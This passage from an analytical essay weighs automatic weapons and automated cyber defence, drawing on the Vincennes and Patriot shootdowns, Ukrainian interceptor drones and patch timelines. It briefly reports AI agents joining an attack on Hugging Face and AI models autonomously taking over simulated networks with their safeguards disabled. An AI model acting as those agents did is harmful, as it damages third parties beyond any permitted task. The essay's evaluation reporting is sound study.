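5. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than a minute for his final decision. He fired when the aircraft was about nine miles away.

Medical experts suggested this could be a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an event reject information that does not fit it. Intelligence reports had warned the crew of a possible attack that weekend. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* quotes the chief investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, as blaming stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data".

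Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have been decisive. Both defended Rogers's decision, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. They were judging a fellow American officer, so their verdict on him deserves less weight than the recorded data.

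The computer had the right altitude when the people did not, which is a fair point in favour of automation. But Crowe noted that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type, so a computer would have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft. The regional command already had such a rule, which was to label all tracks that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist ordered his staff to correct it. A computer following that rule would have presumed that every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas was hostile.

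Rogers also had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft did not answer warnings, but he waited because his crew had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. The aircraft was flying at five or six miles a minute, so waiting gave the crew about two more minutes to discover the mistake. They didn't use that time well, but they wouldn't have had it under an automatic rule to fire at 20 miles.

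### Patriot in Iraq

The US Army first used Patriot's automatic mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to Hawley, the war left the army complacent about the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Ali al Salem airbase in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Energy Daily reports that the British inquiry found several causes. The aircraft's encrypted identification had failed, and the battery did not have the codes loaded to receive its simpler backup signal. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were also generic, although Iraq was flying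 no aircraft that could have launched one.

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any shot. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so under the new precaution the order to prepare also allowed them to fire, and the first available launcher did. Hawley explains that the interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot.

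In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile system, but nobody died.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three main shortcomings. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries received too little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was also largely automatic, and the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The board said this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired only nine missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

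These figures show how a low error rate can still produce a dangerous weapon. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, so on this crude measure the system treated friendly flights correctly more than 99.99% of the time. But it engaged only nine real missiles, so the share of its engagements that hit friendly aircraft was:

2 ÷ (9 + 2) = 18%

The US Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the number of mistakes had stayed the same, the percentage would have been about 0.2%. An automatic mode designed for saturation attacks is therefore most dangerous at other times.

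The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The US Air Force had already gone further after the second shootdown, forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, but against a stronger enemy the loss of trust could have led to more deaths than the original mistakes.

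### Automation bias and the supervisor's veto

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and to look less hard for evidence against it. The Patriot crews had learned this habit in training. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow aircraft had "atrophied". The Vincennes is a weaker example, because its crew trusted one another's spoken reports over accurate information on their screens.

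Hawley had warned about the problem in an unpublished 1992 paper. Automation makes routine work easier, so organisations conclude that operators need less skill. After 1991 the army reduced both the experience and the training of its Patriot crews. But a supervisor has to intervene in the unusual cases that the computer handles badly, which takes deeper knowledge of the system than following its advice. In Hawley's view, an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the official policy on human control.

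The job is also hard to do for long. Major General Michael Vane described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute the operator must notice the alarm, work out what the computer has concluded, find independent information, and decide whether to object. An operator with only five seconds may manage just the first two steps. If the only evidence on the screen is the computer's classification, even a careful operator has no grounds for disagreeing with it.

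More objections are not always better, however. A supervisor might, for example, stop half of the computer's wrong shots but also 1% of the right ones.

| | Heavy raid | Quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Correct shots proposed | 995 | 5 |
| Wrong shots proposed | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong shots the supervisor prevents | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Missiles the supervisor lets through | about 10 | 0.05 |

In the heavy raid, the supervisor saves two or three friendly aircraft but lets ten missiles through, which could easily be worse than losing the aircraft. Kendall's warning that anyone who intervenes will lose fits this case. In the quiet period, having a supervisor is almost entirely beneficial, but boredom and trust in the machine also make people least likely to object then.

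Hawley accepts that some situations clearly require the automatic mode, and warns that crews who supervise too closely in a saturation attack could be overwhelmed. The obvious remedy is to use automatic mode only during heavy raids, but changing modes also creates risks. In April 2003, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready either did not know which mode his batteries were in or had forgotten.

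### Drones over Ukraine

The largest test of automated air defence is now in Ukraine, where the targets are drones that cost far less than the missiles Patriot was built to intercept. For long-range attacks, Russia used to launch propeller-driven Shahed drones, which fly at up to 185 km/h. This year it has turned to jet-powered versions, the fastest of which reaches about 600 km/h. Russia launched 350 jet drones in June and 2,800 in August, according to N1's *Ukrajinci razvili novi dron za borbu protiv najbržih ruskih letjelica*.

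| Period in 2026 | All drones stopped | Jet-powered | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | – | 55% or 57% | – |
| October | 75% | 66% | 89% |
| 22–28 November | 83% | 77% | 91% |

President Volodymyr Zelensky gave the September figure, which N1 reports as 55% and the Kyiv Independent's *New interceptor drone destroys two Russian Geran-5 drones in first week* as 57%. The later figures come from Ukraine's General Staff, as reported in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The November count includes decoys and drones disabled by jamming. Ukraine has a reason to present its defences favourably, but it also published the unflattering September figure.

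Even with the improvement, speed makes a large difference. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that 255 jet drones escaped in the November week, compared with roughly 70 of the others. This is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it looks, because it mostly concerns how fast the aircraft fly rather than how fast anyone decides. A propeller drone takes about six and a half minutes to cover 20 km, and the fastest jet takes two. A five-second human approval uses little of those two minutes. Having an interceptor slower than its target is a much bigger handicap, because it can't catch up from behind and must already be in the right place.

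### Interceptor drones and their operators

Much of Ukraine's defence against drones has come from interceptor drones, small aircraft that chase and destroy attacking drones. In February the commander of Ukraine's unmanned air defences said that interceptors destroyed about 30% of the drones the country brought down (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine reports that Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in a year and that more than 60% of their missions succeed.

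In NV's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026), a defence ministry adviser put the average cost of the interceptor drones at up to $3,000. If each mission uses one interceptor and 60% succeed, a kill costs up to $3,000 ÷ 0.6 = $5,000, not counting radars and crews. A Patriot missile costs more than $3 million, or at least 600 times as much. Supply limits the use of Patriots even more than cost does. Just Security notes that Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months.

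The same cost comparison is less favourable to the defender at the front. Between 29 October and 4 November, Russia launched 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones there, and Ukraine says it stopped 7,225, or 91%. A basic Molniya costs about $1,500, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026), so spending $5,000 to stop one would cost the defender over three times what the drone cost the attacker. Ukraine has not said which weapons stopped these drones, and guns or jamming may have cost less.

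People still do a lot of the work. In June Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a combat test near Kharkiv of technology that he said automates 95% of an interception. The operator chooses a target on a screen and clicks once, and the drone flies towards it, recognises the Shahed and homes in (InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026)). Even if that figure is right, the operator still chooses the target, so the system falls outside the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

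Fedorov, now a private entrepreneur, wants his new interceptor to detect and intercept drones with no operator, according to a Telegram post reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Former Defense Minister showcases combat results of new interceptor drone*. In October, a person was flying it when it shot down two of the fastest jet drones over Kyiv. UNITED24 Media describes another project, still in development, that would let a few operators manage large numbers of interceptors. This would reduce the need for pilots, whose shortage is a bigger constraint for Ukraine than reaction time.

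### Guns, lasers and microwaves

Automated guns like Phalanx are also used on land. In Iraq, American forces used a version of Phalanx to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells, with ammunition that exploded in the air so that it would not fall on people below. Guns are cheap to fire, but each protects only a small area, and a country cannot put one beside every building.

Lasers and microwave weapons could make each shot even cheaper. The British defence ministry has estimated that a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about £10 and one from a radio-frequency weapon about 10 pence. These figures cover little more than the energy and exclude the cost of the weapon and its crew. A computer has to aim a laser because no person could hold the beam on one spot of a moving drone, but a person can still choose which drone to target.

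A laser also has to stay on its target. If it needs five seconds for each drone, it can destroy 12 a minute, as many as the lone operator in the earlier example could approve, so removing the operator would not speed up the defence. Microwaves can disable several drones at once, which makes them useful against drones flying in a tight group. But they may also disable friendly drones in the beam, and an operator cannot approve the targets in a beam one by one.

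### When automatic fire has been safe

Automatic defences have worked best against munitions, in a small area with few civilians, for short periods, and when the targets were easy to recognise. If any one of these conditions is missing, mistakes become more harmful or more frequent.

Firing by mistake is more serious when the target is a crewed aircraft than when it is a missile, because it can kill people rather than just waste ammunition. The Patriot cases show that this risk remains even when the intended target is a munition. The batteries were there to stop missiles, but the computer could mistake aircraft flying through the same airspace for missiles.

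A small area helps because the defender can know what else is in it. A ship in open water can treat almost anything fast and low as a threat, and its commander can warn friendly pilots to keep away. The Vincennes, however, was near Bandar Abbas, with an airfield and a civilian air route within range. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, so a large object approaching Kyiv at night is not an airliner, though friendly drones and aircraft still fly there. A country at peace that adopted Ukraine's interceptors would also have to avoid hitting airliners.

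The longer a battery stays in automatic mode, the more likely it is to fire at a false track. Suppose the chance of its producing a false track and firing at it is one in 1,000 each hour. The risk is 0.1% over a one-hour raid, but about 51% over 30 days (1 − 0.999⁷²⁰). Crews should therefore switch the mode off when a raid ends, even though the next may begin without warning.

Recognition depends on both enemy and friendly forces. Few other objects follow a path like a ballistic missile's, but a low-flying drone may look much like a friendly one, and an opponent can imitate whatever the computer ignores. In February 1991, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse radar, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

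The record therefore strongly supports automatic fire against missiles approaching a ship, and reasonably supports automatic interceptors against attack drones in closed airspace. It gives much less support to automatic fire at crewed aircraft, and almost no precedent for weapons that choose vehicles or people on the ground as targets. In ground combat, soldiers can surrender, civilians drive the same trucks as armies, and a fight in a town may last for weeks.

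Modern AI probably recognises objects far better than the computers of 1988 or 2003, as supporters of wider automation may argue, but the rarer real targets are, the more accurate it has to be. In a town with 10,000 vehicles, of which ten belong to the enemy, a system that classifies 99.9% of vehicles correctly would find nearly all ten, but would also mark about ten civilian vehicles as hostile. About half of the vehicles it attacked would then be civilian.

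## Automated cyber defence

People who defend computer networks have fewer reasons than air-defence crews to distrust automation, because attack and defence are both software and a mistake usually causes financial loss rather than deaths. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the case for machine speed is easier to make for cyber defence than for physical weapons. AI tools can now find a flaw in a program and write a correction, but the correction then waits for a person to review it. The author wants people to keep making most military decisions but objects to this delay, and fears that the review may be "the step that ensures we lose" if the attacker's software acts without one.

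Premise 4 comes up again here. There is better evidence about it for networks than for most battlefields, because security companies record when flaws become public, when attackers first use them and when organisations fix them.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Software flaws usually become public through CVE, a shared catalogue that gives each one a number. The Cipher Brief relies on the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation, meaning its use by attackers to break in. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* (2026), the clock's average fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026, and the clock projects one minute by 2028.

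Other counts differ widely. Google's researchers count from the release of the patch, the software maker's correction. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that their average was 63 days in 2018. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the 2025 average at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before there was a patch. The security company VulnCheck uses the median and counts from CVE publication. Its figure fell from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

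| Source | Time measured | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | Disclosure to first exploit (mean) | Nearly a year (2021) | Just over a day (2026) |
| Google | Patch release to first exploitation (mean) | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication to first known exploitation (median) | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

All three show attackers getting faster, but the Zero Day Clock probably exaggerates the change. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) criticises the project for not defining "exploit", which could mean anything from code that works once in a laboratory to a tool that criminals have used. Almost nobody was systematically tracking exploitation in 2018, when the clock's data begin. If the clock groups flaws by year of publication, its recent figures are also biased towards quick cases, because a flaw published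 in 2026 but first exploited in 2029 cannot yet appear in the 2026 figure. According to Zero Day Clock, the forecast comes from fitting an exponential curve to these data. Such a curve keeps falling even if attackers cannot get any faster.

A few extreme cases can also distort an average. Rapid7, another security company, measured how long serious flaws took to enter the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The latest median was 5 days, but a few slow cases raised the mean to 28.5. Similarly, a few attacks long before the patch could pull the mean in Google's figures below zero.

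VulnCheck's numbers are more useful because they include the whole spread. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited, or that first entered its list, in the first half of the year:

- For 116 of them (23%), exploitation began on or before the day of publication.
- For 75 (15%), it began within the next month or so.
- For 304 (61%), it began later, and 55 of these flaws had been public for more than four years.

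An organisation that patched everything within a month of publication would have fixed about three in five flaws before the first known attack. For 23% of flaws, even an instant response to publication would have come too late for the first victims, though it would still have protected organisations that attackers had not yet reached. Responding hours or days sooner matters most for the remaining 15%, which were first known to be attacked within a month after publication. The real time from publication to first attack may be somewhat shorter, because researchers can take weeks to notice an attack.

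### Why patching takes 43 days

Most organisations take more than a month to patch flaws. Verizon's annual study of data breaches covered more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to fully patch a flaw on CISA's list was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The data end in October 2025 (CPO Magazine, 2026), so the AI models of 2026 cannot explain the decline.

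The main reason seems to be the number of flaws. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, which draws on more than a billion patching records, found that the volume of critical flaws had grown 6.5 times over four years. The share still open after a week had also risen, as had the share still open after a month. Qualys sells patch-management software, but Verizon's researchers also blamed too many flaws and too little time.

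The Cipher Brief's complaint about human review looks weaker given these figures. If a person spends an hour reviewing a patch that takes 43 days to install, removing the review saves about 0.1% of the time (1 of 1,032 hours). The rest is spent finding the affected machines, testing the patch, and waiting until the organisation can switch the machines off. Automation could shorten much of this work while leaving people the right to approve the result.

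Many break-ins don't involve a new flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more attacks with autonomous hacking tools since September 2026. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes how these tools look for systems open to the internet and try lists of weak passwords. They can find a weakness in minutes that nobody had noticed for years. An organisation that had already replaced its weak passwords would not need to respond that quickly.

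### Simulated attacks by AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a network that takes 32 steps to take over, or an estimated 20 hours of work for a person. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish at all. By May a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also finished in 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment, which no model had completed before.

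AISI also estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that the two newest models had exceeded even the faster trend. The estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

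The networks in those tests had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI's next published test, Zero Energy, was harder, with strong security controls, automated protection on its computers and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had taken it over in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

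Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons to interpret the result cautiously. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no security team. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI considers the result a lower bound, since better tools or a larger budget could improve it.

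These attacks were slow by the standards of missile defence. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, and just over five hours in its fastest run. A defender who noticed the median attack halfway through would have more than seven hours left, and waiting five minutes for approval would use about 1% of that time. Noticing the attack is harder. In the break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Better detection would save those defenders far more time than faster approval.

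Cost may matter more than speed. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, so an attacker with $100,000 could pay for nearly 600 attempts. These might not overwhelm targets that each have their own defenders, but a security company that watches hundreds of customers could face something like a saturation attack. AI agents can also act together in large numbers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

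### Detect, isolate, patch, restore

An automated defence has to detect an intruder, stop it from spreading, close the way in and repair the damage. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, describe "self-healing" networks that do all of this without human help. They cite a 78.5% reduction in repair time, but warn that such a system may overreact to harmless events. Whether a step needs human approval should depend on how easily people can undo it.

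| Step | What the software does | Can staff undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Looks for unusual activity and raises an alarm | Nothing to undo | Not needed |
| Isolate | Cuts a computer or account off from the network | Yes, usually in minutes | Not needed for ordinary computers |
| Patch | Installs a correction | Usually, if it keeps the old version | Needed for critical systems |
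| Restore | Wipes the machine and reloads a backup | Often not | Needed |

The case for machine speed is strongest for isolation. In 2022 criminals who broke into a network took a median of more than eight hours to hand over access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025 this had fallen to 22 seconds, which is too short for a person to study an alarm and approve a response. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so most of the speed comes from preparation.

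Once the software has isolated the computer, the intruder can no longer use it to reach other machines, so staff can take several hours to decide whether to patch or wipe it. This helps only if the software has found every machine the intruder controls.

Restoring from a backup needs more care because it can erase recent work and the evidence of how the intruder got in. The backup may also contain the intruder's software. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now try to delete backups, and recommends keeping copies that nobody can alter on storage separate from the main network. Software with permission to overwrite every backup would be a valuable target for these groups.

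### What a false alarm costs

Even a reversible step has a price. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, C the cost of isolating a machine by mistake, and L the extra damage that an intruder would do while a person checked. Immediate isolation is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives:

minimum p = C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $25 in lost work, and that waiting half an hour for a check would let a real intruder do $10,000 of damage. The software should isolate the laptop immediately if the probability of a real intrusion is above 0.25%. If the machine instead takes a shop's online orders and wrongly isolating it costs $25,000, the probability must be above 71%.

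Real attacks are rare, so p, the probability that an alarm is real, is usually low. A network with ten false alarms a day and one real attack a month has about 300 false alarms for each real attack, which makes p about 0.33%. The software should therefore isolate the laptop automatically but ask a person before isolating the shop's server.

If someone on duty could check each alarm in a minute, L would fall to $1,000, the minimum for the laptop would rise to 2.4%, and asking would become the better choice. Checking 300 alarms a month would take only five hours, though someone would have to be available at all times.

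The calculation treats each alarm separately, but automated defences can make the same mistake on thousands of machines at once. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a vital Windows file for a virus and quarantined it. The quarantine was reversible in principle, but computers around the world kept restarting or lost their network connections, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Some hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients without serious injuries.

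An attacker could also cause false alarms deliberately so that the defence shuts down its own network. A limit on how many machines the software may isolate in an hour would reduce both dangers, but it would slow the response to a real attack that spread quickly.

### Machines that write patches

DARPA showed in 2016 that software could find and fix flaws without human help. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, seven autonomous machines defended their own programs and attacked one another's. The programs were simplified ones that DARPA had commissioned for the event. The scoring also counted whether each machine's programs still worked properly, so a patch that closed a flaw but broke the program could lose points. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against teams of human hackers and finished last.

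Its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. By DARPA's count, the seven systems in the August 2025 final together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. On average, they took 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11.

This is strong evidence that machines can write patches faster and more cheaply than people, at least for this kind of software. Writing patches faster does less to shorten the 43 days in Verizon's study, because those organisations were often waiting to install patches, and a patch written in 45 minutes still has to reach every affected computer. The speed matters more to the people who maintain the software, especially if attackers already know about the flaw.

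### Where defence turns into attack

To show that a flaw is real, a tool usually has to produce an input that triggers it, and that input can give an attacker a head start. DARPA's systems found at least 11 planted flaws (54 − 43) that they could not fix. Anyone with such a list can attack the software immediately, but defending it takes longer. Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the new version of a program with the old one to see what was wrong.

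Attackers and defenders already use the same AI models and tools. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to search a test version of its own cloud platform, and fixed several real problems the models found. The autonomous tools used in the attacks that worried the NCSC were originally meant for testing one's own security, and some are free to download. Defensive systems are especially hard to tell from offensive ones in cyber security, because the only difference may be whether the network's owner has given permission.

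So far, defenders may be gaining more than attackers from AI that finds flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence that attackers had used only 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 published flaws that VulnCheck knew researchers had discovered with AI tools. But the count cannot include flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret. The advantage could also shift as more people get access to such AI. Haigh expects freely downloadable models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

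Automated counter-attack is much harder to justify than automated patching. Attackers commonly work through computers they have taken over, so the machine at the other end of the connection may belong to a hospital or a school. Software that disabled it would harm an innocent third party, and might leave the attacker free to continue from another machine. In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, told Wired about an agency programme called MonsterMind that would retaliate against cyberattacks automatically. He warned that someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia. The claim that the programme existed rests on his account, but any system that retaliates automatically would face the same problem.

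Time pressure justifies isolation but not retaliation, because a defender who has cut the connection is no longer losing anything through it and can take a week to find out who was responsible. There may be exceptions, such as a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked machines, where isolation would only help the attacker take the victim offline. Even then, filtering the traffic or asking internet providers to block it does less harm than breaking into the machines that send it.

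### From networks to physical weapons

Automation is easier to justify in cyber defence mainly because mistakes do less harm. People can sometimes respond fast enough themselves. The fast missile in the earlier example reaches the ship 32 seconds after the radar detects it, while AISI's simulated intruders needed hours. A navy may therefore have a stronger reason to fire automatically than a company has to patch automatically, even though the navy's mistakes are worse.

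Network defenders can also correct mistakes in ways that missile-defence crews cannot. They can try a patch on a copy of the system, install it on a few machines first and remove it if something breaks. One successful patch can protect every copy of a program, whereas an interceptor stops at most one missile. Isolating machines mostly affects the defender's own equipment, but an interceptor may hit somebody else's airliner.

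Taking a quick, reversible step to gain time carries over only partly from cyber defence to missile defence. A warship's computer could sound an alarm, turn the ship or start jamming a missile's radar without human approval. These measures might make the missile miss, but they rarely give the crew hours to think. A company that accepts the lost business can stop an intrusion by disconnecting its own computers, but a captain has no similar way to stop an approaching missile. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too wildly, and that war has no good equivalent.

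## Why defensive systems are hard to tell from offensive ones

A security test and a cyberattack can use the same software. Weapons, unlike software, have a size, range and location that foreign observers can sometimes measure. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, diplomats hoped to use such features to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought this was impossible, because the answer depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons clearly belonged on one side of the line, even if nobody could say exactly where it ran. Automation strengthens Madariaga's case, because much of what makes an automated weapon offensive may be in its software.

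### Jervis's four situations

In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. In his definition, attackers have the advantage if it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. These two factors combine to give four possible situations.

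| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers can't tell the forces apart** | Most dangerous: states that only want safety buy the same weapons as aggressors and may strike first | Milder: a state's new forces protect it more than they threaten its neighbours |
| **Observers can tell the forces apart** | Aggression can succeed, but peaceful states can recognise one another and get warning of an attack | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

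Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous situation. Its leaders believed that attackers had a large advantage and saw little difference between an army built to attack and one built to defend, so once war seemed likely, each government had a strong reason to mobilise first. Most of history has been less dangerous because forts and obstacles helped defenders, although the armies and mobile guns behind them could also attack.

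Jervis imagined a world where observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones but attackers have the advantage. Both sides keep their nuclear missiles on submarines, and both have become very good at finding submarines. Either side could show that it had no plans to attack if it chose not to build submarine-hunting forces, though it would be tempted to build them for its own protection.

His example of the safest situation is Europe in the same decade before 1914. In his view, even Germany, with enemies on both sides, could have made itself secure by defensive means if its leaders had understood the technology of the time, including machine guns and barbed wire. Instead, they acted on their belief that the attacker had the advantage. Officials who are convinced that machine speed favours the attacker could make the same mistake.

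Automated defence can fall in more than one place in the table. Jervis measured the advantage partly by cost, asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar that its rival spends on attacking forces. At up to $5,000 per kill, Ukraine's interceptor drones save money against a $50,000 attack drone but not against a basic Molniya, so which side has the advantage depends on which drone is attacking. He also asked whether a state does better by striking first or by waiting, which matters more in a crisis. A defence that is always ready reduces what an attacker gains from surprise.

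Some designs of automated defence are easier to recognise as defensive than others. A gun bolted to a warship's deck is plainly there to stop missiles and aircraft, but the purpose of a swarm of interceptor drones is more ambiguous.

### An air base with 200 interceptor drones

In this invented case, country A has an air base 30 km from its border with country B and keeps 200 interceptor drones there, in launch boxes beside the runway. Each drone flies at 300 km/h for six minutes, which gives it a range of 30 km, and carries half a kilogram of explosive. The base's radar finds incoming drones, software assigns each interceptor a target, and the interceptor homes in with its own camera. B has an airfield 50 km from the border and 80 km from A's base, and wants to know whether the interceptors could attack it.

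### Shared parts

Attacking and defending weapons both have to find a target, recognise it and avoid duplicating other weapons' work. The software that stops two of A's interceptors from chasing the same drone could also spread an attack across a row of parked aircraft. Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that militaries can add autonomy to virtually any weapon or vehicle, so autonomy's effect on attack and defence depends on which uses matter most. Swarms may overwhelm air defences, for example, while similar technology improves those defences.

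The only part A would have to change much is the recognition software. It now recognizes small drones in flight, and A would have to retrain it to recognize parked aircraft from above. This is probably easier, since parked aircraft are large and don't move. A could do the retraining at a desk, using photographs, without B seeing anything.

### Range and mobility

Range is B's best evidence of whether A's interceptors are defensive. A committee of military experts at an interwar conference concluded that weapons that could not move under their own power, or took a long time to move, were useful only for defending a state's own territory. A's interceptors can move, but their batteries run out at the border. To reach B's airfield from their base, they would need to fly for 16 minutes instead of six, which would require a bigger battery and probably a bigger drone.

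A could also truck the drones' launch boxes to the border, which would cut the flight to ten minutes. Ukraine went further in Operation Spiderweb, hiding drones deep inside Russia before launching them. A short-range weapon is therefore reassuring only if its owner cannot easily move the launcher.

A mobile defence can support an invasion without attacking anything on the ground. In 1973 Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles kept Israeli aircraft away from the battlefield while its army crossed the Suez Canal. Jervis thought the attack would have been impossible without the missiles. Kallenborn writes more generally that tactical defences can protect an invading force from the defenders' attacks. If A put its interceptors on trucks, they could escort its tanks into B while only shooting down drones.

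### A change of software

Software settings determine what the swarm treats as a target, where it may fly, and whether a person must approve each attack. A could add parked aircraft to the target list, extend the permitted area beyond the border, and let the drones navigate without the base's radar. It could install these changes on all 200 drones overnight.

No software update would get a drone with a six-minute battery to an airfield 80 km away. But A has a good defensive reason to want more endurance, because a slow interceptor could then circle and wait for jet-powered drones. Interceptors that could circle for 20 minutes would have enough power to reach the airfield, and only their software would keep them from attacking it.

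Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues point out that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on its mission (*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, 2025). They argue that regulators should judge weapons by how they behave and that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" are too vague. State A could honestly tell state B that its interceptors only attack drones, but that might no longer be true a week later.

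### Striking the launchers first

Shooting down drones one at a time is expensive compared with destroying the vehicle that launches them. Each launch vehicle in China's Atlas system reportedly carries 48 drones. At $5,000 per kill, shooting them all down would cost $240,000, whereas one successful attack on the vehicle before it fired would stop all 48. Military planners call such attacks "left of launch" because they happen before the launch, which puts them to its left on a timeline.

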